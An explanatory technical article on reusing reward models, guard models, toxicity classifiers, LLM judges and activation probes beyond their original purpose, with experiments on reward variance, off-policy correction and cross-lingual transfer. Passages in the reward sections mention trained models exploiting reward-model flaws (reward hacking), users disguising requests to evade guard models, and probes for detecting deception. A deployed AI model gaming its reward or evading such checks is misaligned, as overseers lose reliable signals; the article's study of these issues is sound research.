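# Reusing reward models and safety classifiers outside the purpose they were built for

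## Graders, and what changes when one is reused

In work on language models, a grader is any automatic system that scores or labels a model's input, its output, or the numbers it computes in between. Developers use graders to train models, pick the best of several draft answers, block dangerous requests and compare models. People could do all of this grading themselves, and still do when there is little to grade.

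The builders of a grader usually have one purpose in mind. They collect texts of a certain sort, get people or other models to label them under certain rules, and check the finished grader on more texts of the same sort. Then somebody else uses it for another purpose, such as evaluating chatbots with a filter built for newspaper comments. This sometimes works well, but it can also produce numbers that mean very little, and nobody can tell which has happened from the numbers alone.

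### Five kinds of grader

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for better answers. It learns from preference data, in which each prompt comes with two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The marks can come from human rankings, checks against known answers or another language model's judgment (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). In the best-known use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score higher. The language model being adjusted is the trained model, which machine-learning papers call the "policy" (unrelated to content policies). Developers also use reward models to filter training data and for best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and the user sees only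 the one that scores highest.

Most reward models rely on a formula that goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose someone asks how to boil an egg, and the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and the formula gives about 0.82, so the prediction is that a labeller would prefer the first answer about 82 times in 100. In training, each labelled pair carries a penalty, the natural logarithm of 1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score). Here it comes to 0.20 if the labeller did choose the first answer and 1.70 if the labeller chose the second. Training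 adjusts the reward model until the average penalty over all the pairs is low.

If the two scores change to 12.0 and 10.5, the difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the penalty stay the same. As the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out, this kind of training constrains only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. A score of 2.0 therefore has no fixed meaning, and scores for the egg question may not be comparable with scores for a question about tax. This doesn't matter when choosing the best of ten answers to one prompt, but it is a problem when rejecting every answer that scores below 1.0, whatever the prompt.

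A toxicity classifier takes text, usually short and without the conversation around it, and returns a score for how rude or abusive it is. It learns from comments that human readers have rated. Websites normally use it to hide comments or send them to a human moderator. The most widely used example is Perspective API, a free comment-moderation service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, which scores each text from 0 to 1.

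A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower set of examples, to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Companies use guard models to block unsafe requests before they reach a chatbot, or unsafe answers before they reach the user. *ProGuard* (2025) formally defines the task as taking a user's query and, optionally, the response to it, then labeling each as safe or unsafe and giving the category of harm if either is unsafe. The categories come from a content policy, the written rules that define violations. WildGuard, a widely used guard model, was trained on 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs with labels in 13 risk categories, according to *ExpGuard* (2026); BeaverDam, another guard model, has 14. WildGuard can also report whether the chatbot refused, which makes it useful for research.

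An LLM judge is a language model given written instructions for grading. It reads a prompt and one or more answers, then returns a rating or picks a winner, often with an explanation. It can do this without any grading labels, relying on its general training, though some developers fine-tune judges on collections of verdicts. People use judges mostly to evaluate other models on open-ended tasks that have no answer key. LLM judges and reward models are not sharply separated. Liu and colleagues call a system that writes a critique before giving a reward a "generative reward model", and one that returns the number directly "discriminative".

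Malik and colleagues tested both kinds of grader on the same 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the grader had to pick the one right answer out of four. A conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest average at 84.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, averaged 79.5%. On the benchmark's mathematics questions the order reversed, with Gemini scoring 89.8% and Skywork 77.6%.

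The fifth kind, the probe, takes a language model's activations as input rather than text. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes a passage. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activations passed through the logistic function, that returns the probability of some property, such as the model being deceptive. Researchers fit the weights on activations recorded while the model processed labeled examples, for instance honest and dishonest answers. They usually use probes for monitoring, which adds almost no computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. However, the weights are fitted to one model's activations and are meaningless for another model's without some kind of translation.

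### Thresholds and errors

Most graders can return a number and most decisions need a yes or a no. The threshold is the cut-off between them: block every prompt that scores 0.7 or more, say, and let the rest through. A lower threshold catches more violations and also blocks more harmless prompts. Take 1,000 prompts to a chatbot, of which 100 really do break the content policy, and suppose the guard model performs like this at its chosen threshold:

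| | Violation (100) | Harmless (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model flags it | 90 | 90 |
| Guard model passes it | 10 | 810 |

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the grader flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it passes, here 810 out of 900, which is also 90%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are real violations, here 10%. Half of the 180 flags are false alarms, which many companies could accept.

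If the same guard model is used on a service where only 1 prompt in 100 is a violation, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, then out of 1,000 prompts it will flag 9 of the 10 violations and 99 of the 990 harmless prompts. About 92% of the flags are false alarms. A researcher who used the flagged share to estimate the violation rate would report 10.8% when the true rate is 1%. This happens because the mix of cases has changed, even though the grader is no worse than before. Statisticians have formulas for calculating the true rate from the flagged share.

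Those formulas need the sensitivity and specificity for the new cases, though, and reuse can change these as well. A sensitivity of 90% is an average over the violations in the test set. If that set was full of crude insults and the new service mostly gets polite requests for help with fraud, the 90% is a poor guide to what the grader will catch there.

### Why people reuse graders anyway

Labels for training a new grader are expensive, while an existing grader is often free to download. WildGuard's training set has 86,759 items, and a person labelling one a minute would need about 1,450 hours to label them all. Liu and colleagues also list the costs of training a reward model, running it and maintaining it after deployment. They add that models which score every step of a piece of reasoning often need costly step-by-step labels.

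Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) write in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the API spread partly because it was free and responded in 100 milliseconds. No panel of human readers could have handled studies as large as the ones that used it.

Researchers also reuse graders to make their results comparable with earlier ones. Once well-known tests of language models had Perspective built in, new studies could use it to compare their scores with older ones, and each such study gave later researchers more reason to do the same. This is a reasonable motive, but the comparison is sound only if the grader makes the same errors on both sets of results. If it overrates the toxicity of one model's style but not another's, using it for both doesn't make the comparison fair.

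### Why validity belongs to a use

Psychologists addressed a version of this problem seventy years ago, with tests of people. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote about qualities such as anxiety, for which there is no fully adequate measure to check a test against. They called these qualities constructs, and helpfulness and toxicity are constructs in the same sense. They considered the question "Is this test valid?" naive in a way, because "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A single test can support some inferences but not others.

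Cronbach and Meehl's example was a vocational questionnaire that produced a separate interest score for each occupation. Most students with high engineering scores were working as engineers 19 years later. Cronbach and Meehl thought this gave only weak reason to trust the other scores, since an interest in engineering may settle earlier than an interest in art or management. But if researchers had followed thirty of the scores and all thirty had held up, they thought it would be quibbling to have no confidence in the thirty-first. Evidence can therefore carry over from one use to another when a theory connects the uses and a good number of earlier predictions have been correct. This is probably the best general argument for reusing graders, and it requires far more than one good benchmark result.

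Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that a score depends on the test items, the people responding and the setting, so whether its meaning holds for other groups and settings has to be tested by experiment. Messick also described how a test can leave out part of the construct or measure something extra, as when a science test with difficult wording partly measures reading. The second fault matters a great deal for graders because it can stay hidden. If a reward model gives some credit for length alone, and the longer answers in its test set are also the better ones, its accuracy there will look fine. The fault will show only when someone applies it to a model that writes long, bad answers.

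In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to computer systems. They discuss American software that selects patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, assuming that cost reflects need. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and in one such system only 18% of the selected patients were Black. The software may have forecast costs very well, but cost was a poor measure of need. They also give the example of a kitchen counter built to suit a person's standing height, which is the wrong measurement, however exact, if the person uses a wheelchair.

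Checking a new measure against an older one that nobody has properly validated can create false confidence, since both may share the same flaw. For example, two guard models trained on similar labels may agree with each other and both be wrong.

Recent work applies the same reasoning to AI evaluation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats the validity of LLM judges as a matter of degree that depends on context. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says researchers should first state exactly what they want to infer from a score and the conditions under which that inference would hold. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) raises a concern about combining results that are each sound. For example, a developer may have a good score for a model on questions with the source text supplied, and a law firm or bank may have its own good study of memos that staff review. Neither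 result extends the other, and the local study may replace the benchmark as the evidence for local use.

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) disputes the view that validity belongs to uses. It proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity then depends on the test and the attribute, not on anyone's purposes. This definition is simpler, but it justifies less reuse than one might hope. Differences in helpfulness may cause the differences in a reward model's scores among one model's answers, while differences in length cause them among another's. In that case, what causes the differences in scores has to be checked separately for each model.

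In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) coined the term "portability trap" for the failure to see that a tool designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. They blame programming habits that are otherwise good. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and machine learning practitioners sort problems by their mathematical form, so predicting loan defaults and predicting reoffending both become "binary classification" and seem to call for the same tool. The trap can also occur within a single field, since two courts in different jurisdictions may differ enough that a system built for one does not suit the other.

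### What reuse can change

Six things can differ between the use a grader was built for and the use it gets:

- The graded model. A lab uses a reward model built from one family of language models to train a model from another family, and Malik and colleagues warn that the results can be much worse.
- The language or subject. A reward model that learned from school mathematics scores answers about law, or an English toxicity classifier scores Hindi.
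- The job. Researchers take a toxicity score as a measure of hate speech or political incivility, a habit that Hartmann and colleagues criticise.
- The content policy. A platform adds a rule against medical advice, and its guard model has no such category. Many guard models need new labels or new training at this point, as *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, though some newer ones, such as *SingGuard* (2026), take the current rules as an input.
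- The version. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, so the same sentence could get different scores in different years.
- The threat. A guard model that did well on plainly worded harmful requests meets users who disguise their requests to get past it.

These changes call for different repairs. A new graded model, language, subject or threat changes the cases but mostly not the right answers. Statisticians call this distribution shift, and more labelled examples of the new kind can help. A new job or content policy changes the right answers, so the old labels become part of the problem, and adding more of them would only make the grader apply the wrong standard more consistently. A new version changes the grader itself, even if the cases and the rules stay the same.

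In practice, these changes happen together. A hospital that installs an off-the-shelf guard model on a Spanish-language medical chatbot changes the model being graded, the language, the subject and very likely the content policy. If the flags look wrong, the hospital can't tell from the scores alone which change caused the problem.

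## Using a reward model to train a different language model

A reward model is trained on preferences between answers written by particular language models. Another team may then use it to train a language model that wrote none of those answers. The new model may write longer answers, format them differently or make other kinds of mistakes, so the reward model's accuracy on the old answers is only indirect evidence of its accuracy on the new ones.

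Training adds to the difficulty because each update slightly changes the text the model writes. The updates favour whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. Even a team that trains the same model it collected answers from will eventually have this problem. Researchers call answers from the current version of the trained model "on-policy" and all other answers "off-policy". Public benchmarks for reward models measure accuracy on off-policy answers because their makers can't know which model a reader will train.

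### Choosing among answers and training on scores

Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict a reward model's performance in two uses. The first was best-of-N sampling with N = 16. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early-stage version of an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and similar skills. Each of 113 reward models scored the answers, and the researchers marked only the answer it scored highest. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and their average results on the seven tests was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

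This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a downloaded reward model to choose among answers, though all the answers came from one fairly weak model. The researchers also tried stronger models, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that it made little difference which one was chosen. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The benchmark is therefore likely to be less helpful for choosing between two good reward models than one would expect from the correlation of 0.87.

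The second job was training. The researchers used 17 reward models, one at a time, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the score, and this penalty grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from the ones it started with. The results fall into four groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
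|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, preference data includes the Tulu set | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, some labels deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, preference data from the Skywork set only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The last two columns average different tests, so scores are comparable only within a column. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on the tests in the last column. Training with any of the nine reward models in the first row raised that average to about 60, almost regardless of the reward model's benchmark score. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. The three reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and did best at choosing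 among answers, but training with them gained between 0.4 and 2.3 points.

Three of the runs are fairly comparable because their reward models had the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Two of these reward models started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and scored 60.0 and 59.1 on the benchmark, and the models trained with them reached 59.5 and 60.3. The third started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored 69.4, but the model trained with it reached only 56.4. The two Tulu results differ by 0.8 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise, and the Llama result is 3.1 points below the lower of them, about four times that difference. The gap remained in reruns of the Llama-based reward models with a weaker KL penalty.

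The large penalty is surprising because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are so closely related. Both were trained from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and they differ only in the later training that turned it into a chat model. The PPO runs used only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens with a reward model from an unrelated family such as Qwen or Gemma.

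Malik and colleagues attribute the weaker results in the last row of the table to prompts, since the Skywork preference data contains different prompts from the ones they used in PPO. But the Tulu preference data also contains answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model being trained, so a reward model trained only on the Skywork set lacked both the PPO prompts and that model's answers. Two runs aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

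The researchers also found that reward models tend to rank answers from related language models higher. On 977 prompts with answers from eight language models, reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than the other reward models did, and those built on Llama and Qwen did the same for Llama's and Qwen's answers. The bias is slight, but it persists among reward models with the same training data. This is a direct problem for anyone who uses a reward model to compare language models, because the scores partly depend on which language models are related to the reward model. The bias may also contribute to the poor PPO results, although the researchers didn't test that.

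They advise teams to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model, meaning its data and training settings, rather than its checkpoint, the file of finished weights. A team would then train a new reward model starting from its own language model. This takes computing time but needs no new labels if the preference data is public. The three matched runs support this approach, since the same recipe worked much better when training started from a Tulu model. The prompts in the recipe should resemble the ones the team will train on.

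### Reward variance

A reward model can be excellent at choosing among answers and still poor for training, partly because choosing the best of 16 answers depends only on the order of their scores, while training depends on more than that. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

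They define reward variance for a given prompt x, reward model r and trained model π. Sample many answers y from the trained model, score them all, and take the variance of the scores. An equivalent form uses pairs of answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The variance of the reward is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn at random from the model being trained. Suppose that model gives two answers to a question about boiling an egg, equally often, and one is better. A first reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, for a variance of 0.16. A second uses most of its scale to separate sensible answers from gibberish that this model never writes, and scores them 0.51 and 0.49, for a variance of 0.0001. Both score the better answer higher, so an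 accuracy test would rate them equally.

The second one is a much weaker training signal. Algorithms such as PPO raise the probability of answers that score above the model's average and lower the probability of those below it, in proportion to the difference. If every answer scores about the average, the updates are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time t needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

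$$t \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where π₀ is the model before training, the average runs over the training prompts, and C depends on such things as the size of the gain, the strength of the KL penalty and the maximum length of an answer. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own score. If every prompt were like the egg question, the minimum time with the second reward model would be about 12 times as long as with the first.

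The proof builds on an earlier theorem that the gradient (the direction and size of the next update) is close to zero when reward variance is low. That theorem alone would allow a slow start followed by rapid progress, so the proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small. The gradient therefore can't grow quickly, and the model stays in a flat region for a long time. The analysis assumes infinitely small updates and exact gradients, whereas real training takes finite steps and estimates gradients from samples.

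Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to identify a good reward model for training. A second theorem shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. In the proof, the inaccurate model misranks nearly every pair of answers but gives a very high score to one good answer.

The third theorem matters most for reuse because it shows that the better reward model can depend on the language model being trained. Suppose A and B are both good answers. One reward model gives A a high score and every other answer the same low score, and a second does the same for B. A language model that sometimes writes A and almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model, which scores A above its other answers. The second gives nearly everything it writes the same low score, so training can take arbitrarily long. The order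 reverses for a language model that sometimes writes B and almost never A, even if both language models start out equally good. The second and third theorems cover only a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. They prove that such cases exist, but finding out how common they are requires experiments.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences so that they could get a "true" reward for any answer. They then trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts that came with pairs of Pythia's own answers rather than answers from a public dataset, UltraFeedback. They also made an artificial reward model that ranks every answer exactly as ArmoRM does but gives scores that are closer together. Multiplying all scores by a constant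 changes the variance without changing anything important, so they first put every reward model on the same scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia's own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
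| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The "true" reward itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The 0% row shows the typical case of reuse, where the reward model's data contains nothing from the model it is used to train. Of the five fitted reward models, this one is the most accurate on UltraFeedback answers, which is the kind of accuracy a benchmark reports. On Pythia's own answers, it is the least accurate and has half the variance of the reward model in the first row.

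The artificial reward model ranked answers perfectly but raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the fitted reward models even worked better than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the gains from the fitted reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall. Across the reward models in the table, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial reward model, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with progress. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

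The theorem probably explains only part of the result in the 0% row. Halving the variance raises the minimum training time by only about 26%, because of the cube root. The actual slowdown can be larger, but the lower accuracy on Pythia's answers must also matter.

A second experiment used four public reward models, with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on the original RewardBench, to train several small language models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from one language model to another, as the third theorem predicts, and it wasn't always the most accurate one. The lowest scorer, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward.

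A team can measure reward variance before training, without human labels, by sampling a few answers per prompt from its own model and scoring them with the reward model. A very low variance is a reason to look for another reward model. A high variance means only that the score will probably rise quickly during training, and the team still needs labels to find out whether the answers improve too. Variance may also explain the poor results with Llama-based reward models, but Malik and colleagues don't report it for their 17 runs, so this explanation is only plausible.

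### Training a fresh agent on an old reward

Researchers studied this problem with simulated robots and simple games before most of the work moved to language models. A common method in those settings learns the reward and the behaviour together. An agent acts, a person compares short clips of what it did, a reward function learns from the comparisons, and the agent trains on that reward function before producing more clips. Researchers usually judged the method by how well this agent ended up behaving. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) asked whether the finished reward function could train a new agent from scratch.

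One of their tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They froze each learned reward function, trained new agents on it from scratch and scored them with the true reward, a simple formula based mostly on speed. They also varied how long the original agent trained while the reward function was learning, from 1 million to 8 million time steps, with 2,000 comparisons in every case. Longer training improved the original agent's performance, but new agents trained on the resulting reward functions performed worse.

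They suggest that a well-trained agent's clips nearly all show good running, so the reward function learns to tell good running from slightly better running and gets little data on the awkward movements a new agent starts with. The shorter runs produced clips from across the whole range. The well-trained agent's clips have the same kind of mismatch as the 0% row of the Pythia table, in that the data contains little or nothing like what the new learner produces at the start of its training.

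Another test used a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. With a single learned reward function, some new agents did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. The original agents had spent little time in the outer room, so the data barely constrained the scores there, and the neural network sometimes gave a cell there a very high score by accident. A new agent could settle on that cell. When the researchers averaged five reward functions, each fitted to a different resampling of the data, every new agent did at least as well as its original. Accidental high scores rarely fall on the same cell in all five, so averaging shrinks them.

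It's unclear how much of this carries over to language models. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments and true rewards are simple and that an ensemble may not help at larger scale. In a smaller grid, training the original agent for longer didn't harm new agents in this way. A language model can also write competent text before reinforcement learning begins, so its outputs start much closer to the reward model's data than a robot's random movements do. The nearest equivalent might be a reward model trained mostly on comparisons of outputs from a lab's best model, then used to train a much weaker one.

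Retraining sometimes works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a reward function that a person wrote by hand and got partly wrong. In the paper's traffic simulation, for example, rewarding average speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that no one can merge. The method collects preferences between the resulting behaviour and that of a reference controller, then uses them to learn a correction to add to the original reward function. An extra term in the training objective discourages changes wherever the original function already ranked the behaviours correctly.

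The repaired reward functions reliably trained new agents from different random seeds. Training for longer than during the repair gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic-policy simulations, but performance eventually got worse in an insulin-dosing simulation. A new random seed is a smaller change than a new architecture or a new family of models. A hand-written formula also gives sensible scores in many situations the comparisons didn't cover, an advantage that a reward model learned entirely from preferences lacks. As in the HalfCheetah work, a program generated the preferences from the true reward.

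### Updating the reward model as the answers change

One remedy is to keep refitting the reward model as the language model changes during training. Collecting new comparisons for each refit would work, but it is slow and expensive. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) instead reuse the old comparisons and change how much weight each one gets.

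More of the old data doesn't solve the problem. A reward model can't reproduce human preferences exactly, and fitting it makes the errors smallest where the data is densest, which is on the answers that the language model wrote before training. Once the language model writes different answers, a reward model with smaller errors on those would be better. Even with unlimited comparisons of the original answers, the fitted reward model generally isn't the best one for the current answers, and training with it may never produce the best language model.

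Their correction uses importance weights, a standard statistical method for making one sample stand in for another. Write π₁ for the language model that produced the comparisons and πᵢ for the current one. For a pair with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\;\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\;\pi_1(y^-\mid x)}$$

If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. Refitting the reward model with these weights makes it more accurate on the kind of answer the current model writes, without new labels or answers. The procedure alternates between training the language model and refitting the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues also move the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest model at each round, arguing that the reward model is now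 reliable on that model's answers.

On a summarisation task, the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia beat a reference summary 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with the full method, averaged over three runs. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. The gains on a chatbot task were only about three points. Most of these comparisons used a single run each.

A further test suggests that the importance weights account for less than half of the improvement. In a single run with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving only the reference point of the KL penalty, while keeping the old reward model, gave 67.5%. The raw weights vary so much for long texts that the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 and applied some other smoothing. At that power, even a pair that has become a million times as likely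 gets a weight of only about 1.014, so the weighting is much weaker in practice than in the theory.

The method suits a team that trains the same model it collected answers from. It requires the original comparisons and the probability the original model gave to each answer, and people who download a finished reward model often have neither. Many public preference sets also mix answers from dozens of models, some of them closed. If the new model writes very differently from the old ones, a few comparisons would carry almost all the weight, and reweighting can't supply examples of answers the old models almost never wrote.

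Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, assume that a team has several existing reward models of unknown quality and can still ask people for some labels. Each reward model implies a language model that would be optimal for it. Their practical algorithm compares these language models with the one it is currently training, and uses those that win most often to generate answers for people to label. The old reward models help to find answers worth labelling, but the human labels still determine the final result.

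The argument for this depends on the KL penalty, which makes the best possible language model spread its probability over many answers. Huang and colleagues prove that any candidate whose overall value is close to the best must therefore write the best model's answers reasonably often, so labels on its answers are informative. However, the bound contains a factor that grows like e^(2R/β), where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is nearly 500 million, so the guarantee is of little use for real training runs. The more useful idea is the division of labour, which lets a borrowed reward model be wrong in places without its errors going straight into the trained model.

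### Small models and simulated judges

Most of these experiments don't use human judgments. Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth, and Ackermann and colleagues did the same with a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. This lets a researcher get the true score of every answer at every stage of training, which would cost too much with human judges. Razin's group also tried another reward model as the judge, and Ackermann's group tried OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. Both got similar results, so the findings don't depend on the quirks of one judge.

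A reward model and a simulated judge may share flaws, just as two guard models trained on similar labels may. If a language model learned to exploit a shared flaw during training, it would seem to have improved, so experiments that rely on a simulated judge may understate the harm from reusing a reward model. A simulated judge is also more consistent than a group of people who disagree, which probably makes corrections such as reweighting look easier than they would be in practice. The results from Malik and colleagues are stronger evidence in this respect because most of their tests have answers that a program can check.

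The other limitation is that these researchers trained language models with only 1 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The proof about reward variance doesn't depend on model size, but the lineage penalty was measured on one 8-billion-parameter model and could be smaller or greater in larger ones. Low variance on easy prompts may be a bigger problem for stronger models, because nearly all their answers to those prompts are good and deserve similar scores. Larger reward models might separate such answers better, but these studies don't test that.

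### A calibrated score on a new model's answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, avoided the simulated judge by using mathematics problems with known answers. Their grader is a language model with about 26 billion parameters that reads a problem and a solution and returns the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. It answers the question twice, with the options in both orders, and averages the results. A final step adjusts the probability p with two fitted numbers, a and b:

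$$r=\sigma\big(a\cdot\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}+b\big)$$

They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled solutions from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Then they froze everything and used the score to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B, so the score was reused on a model it had not been fitted on. They could use the answer key to check the score on all 25,600 solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote during training.

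The score was well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a conventional LLM judge using the same underlying model, prompt and calibration data. To calculate this error, the researchers sorted the solutions into ten bins by score and averaged the gaps between each bin's average score and its share of correct solutions, with larger bins counting more. Over the 100 training steps, the average score stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy, so there was no sign that the trained model was learning to get high scores for wrong solutions.

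The trained model's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%. Training with the conventional judge gave 75.5%, and the difference between the two judges is within the noise of a single run. One reason the difference is small is that in 57% of the groups of eight solutions to the same problem, the solutions were either all correct or all wrong. An accurate judge gives such solutions nearly the same score, so the reward variance within these groups is low.

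This is the best case for reuse in this section, but several things made it easier than usual. Whether a final answer is correct is a much clearer question than whether a reply is helpful. The grader was about 15 times the size of the model it trained, and training lasted only 100 steps. Both models come from the Qwen family, so the experiment doesn't test the mismatch of lineage that caused the damage in the PPO runs. The researchers work at FuturixAI, which built the grader.

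Calibration also got worse on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran another experiment on 1,758 problems that the untrained model got right at most three times in eight. The average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were correct, and the calibration error rose to 0.11. The grader still told correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well. But the two fitted numbers came from solutions of mixed difficulty, and the same adjustment gives probabilities that are too high when 83% of the solutions are wrong. Changed prevalence caused the problem again, this time with the same subject and trained model.

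The score still helped on these problems, raising accuracy on the 500-problem set to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% using the answer key. As a fix, the researchers propose refitting the two numbers on about a hundred labelled solutions to hard problems. They haven't yet tried this in training, but they tested it on a fixed set of programming answers. The adjustment from mathematics had left a calibration error of 0.142 on that set, and refitting on a hundred labelled programming answers reduced it to 0.090.

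## Using a reward model in another language or subject

Preference data is plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages. Researchers have also labelled many more step-by-step solutions in mathematics than in law or medicine. A team working in Turkish or on legal questions may therefore want to reuse a reward model trained on English or mathematics data.

### Reward models from other languages

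The best evidence that a reward model can work in another language comes from Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*. They trained reward models for summarisation in six languages from human ratings of summaries, and for dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian from human comparisons of chat replies. They then tested each reward model in every target language for its task. In each test, they started with a language model that could already do the task in the target language and applied the reward model through either best-of-N sampling or PPO training. Judges compared the resulting answers with those the same language model gave without a reward model, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

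Human judges covered the pairings with English or Spanish as the target language. Their win rates for summaries, in per cent, were:

| Language of the reward model | English, best-of-N | Spanish, best-of-N | English, PPO | Spanish, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| English | 60.9 | 67.4 | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 62.6 | 69.0 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 51.9 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 60.6 |
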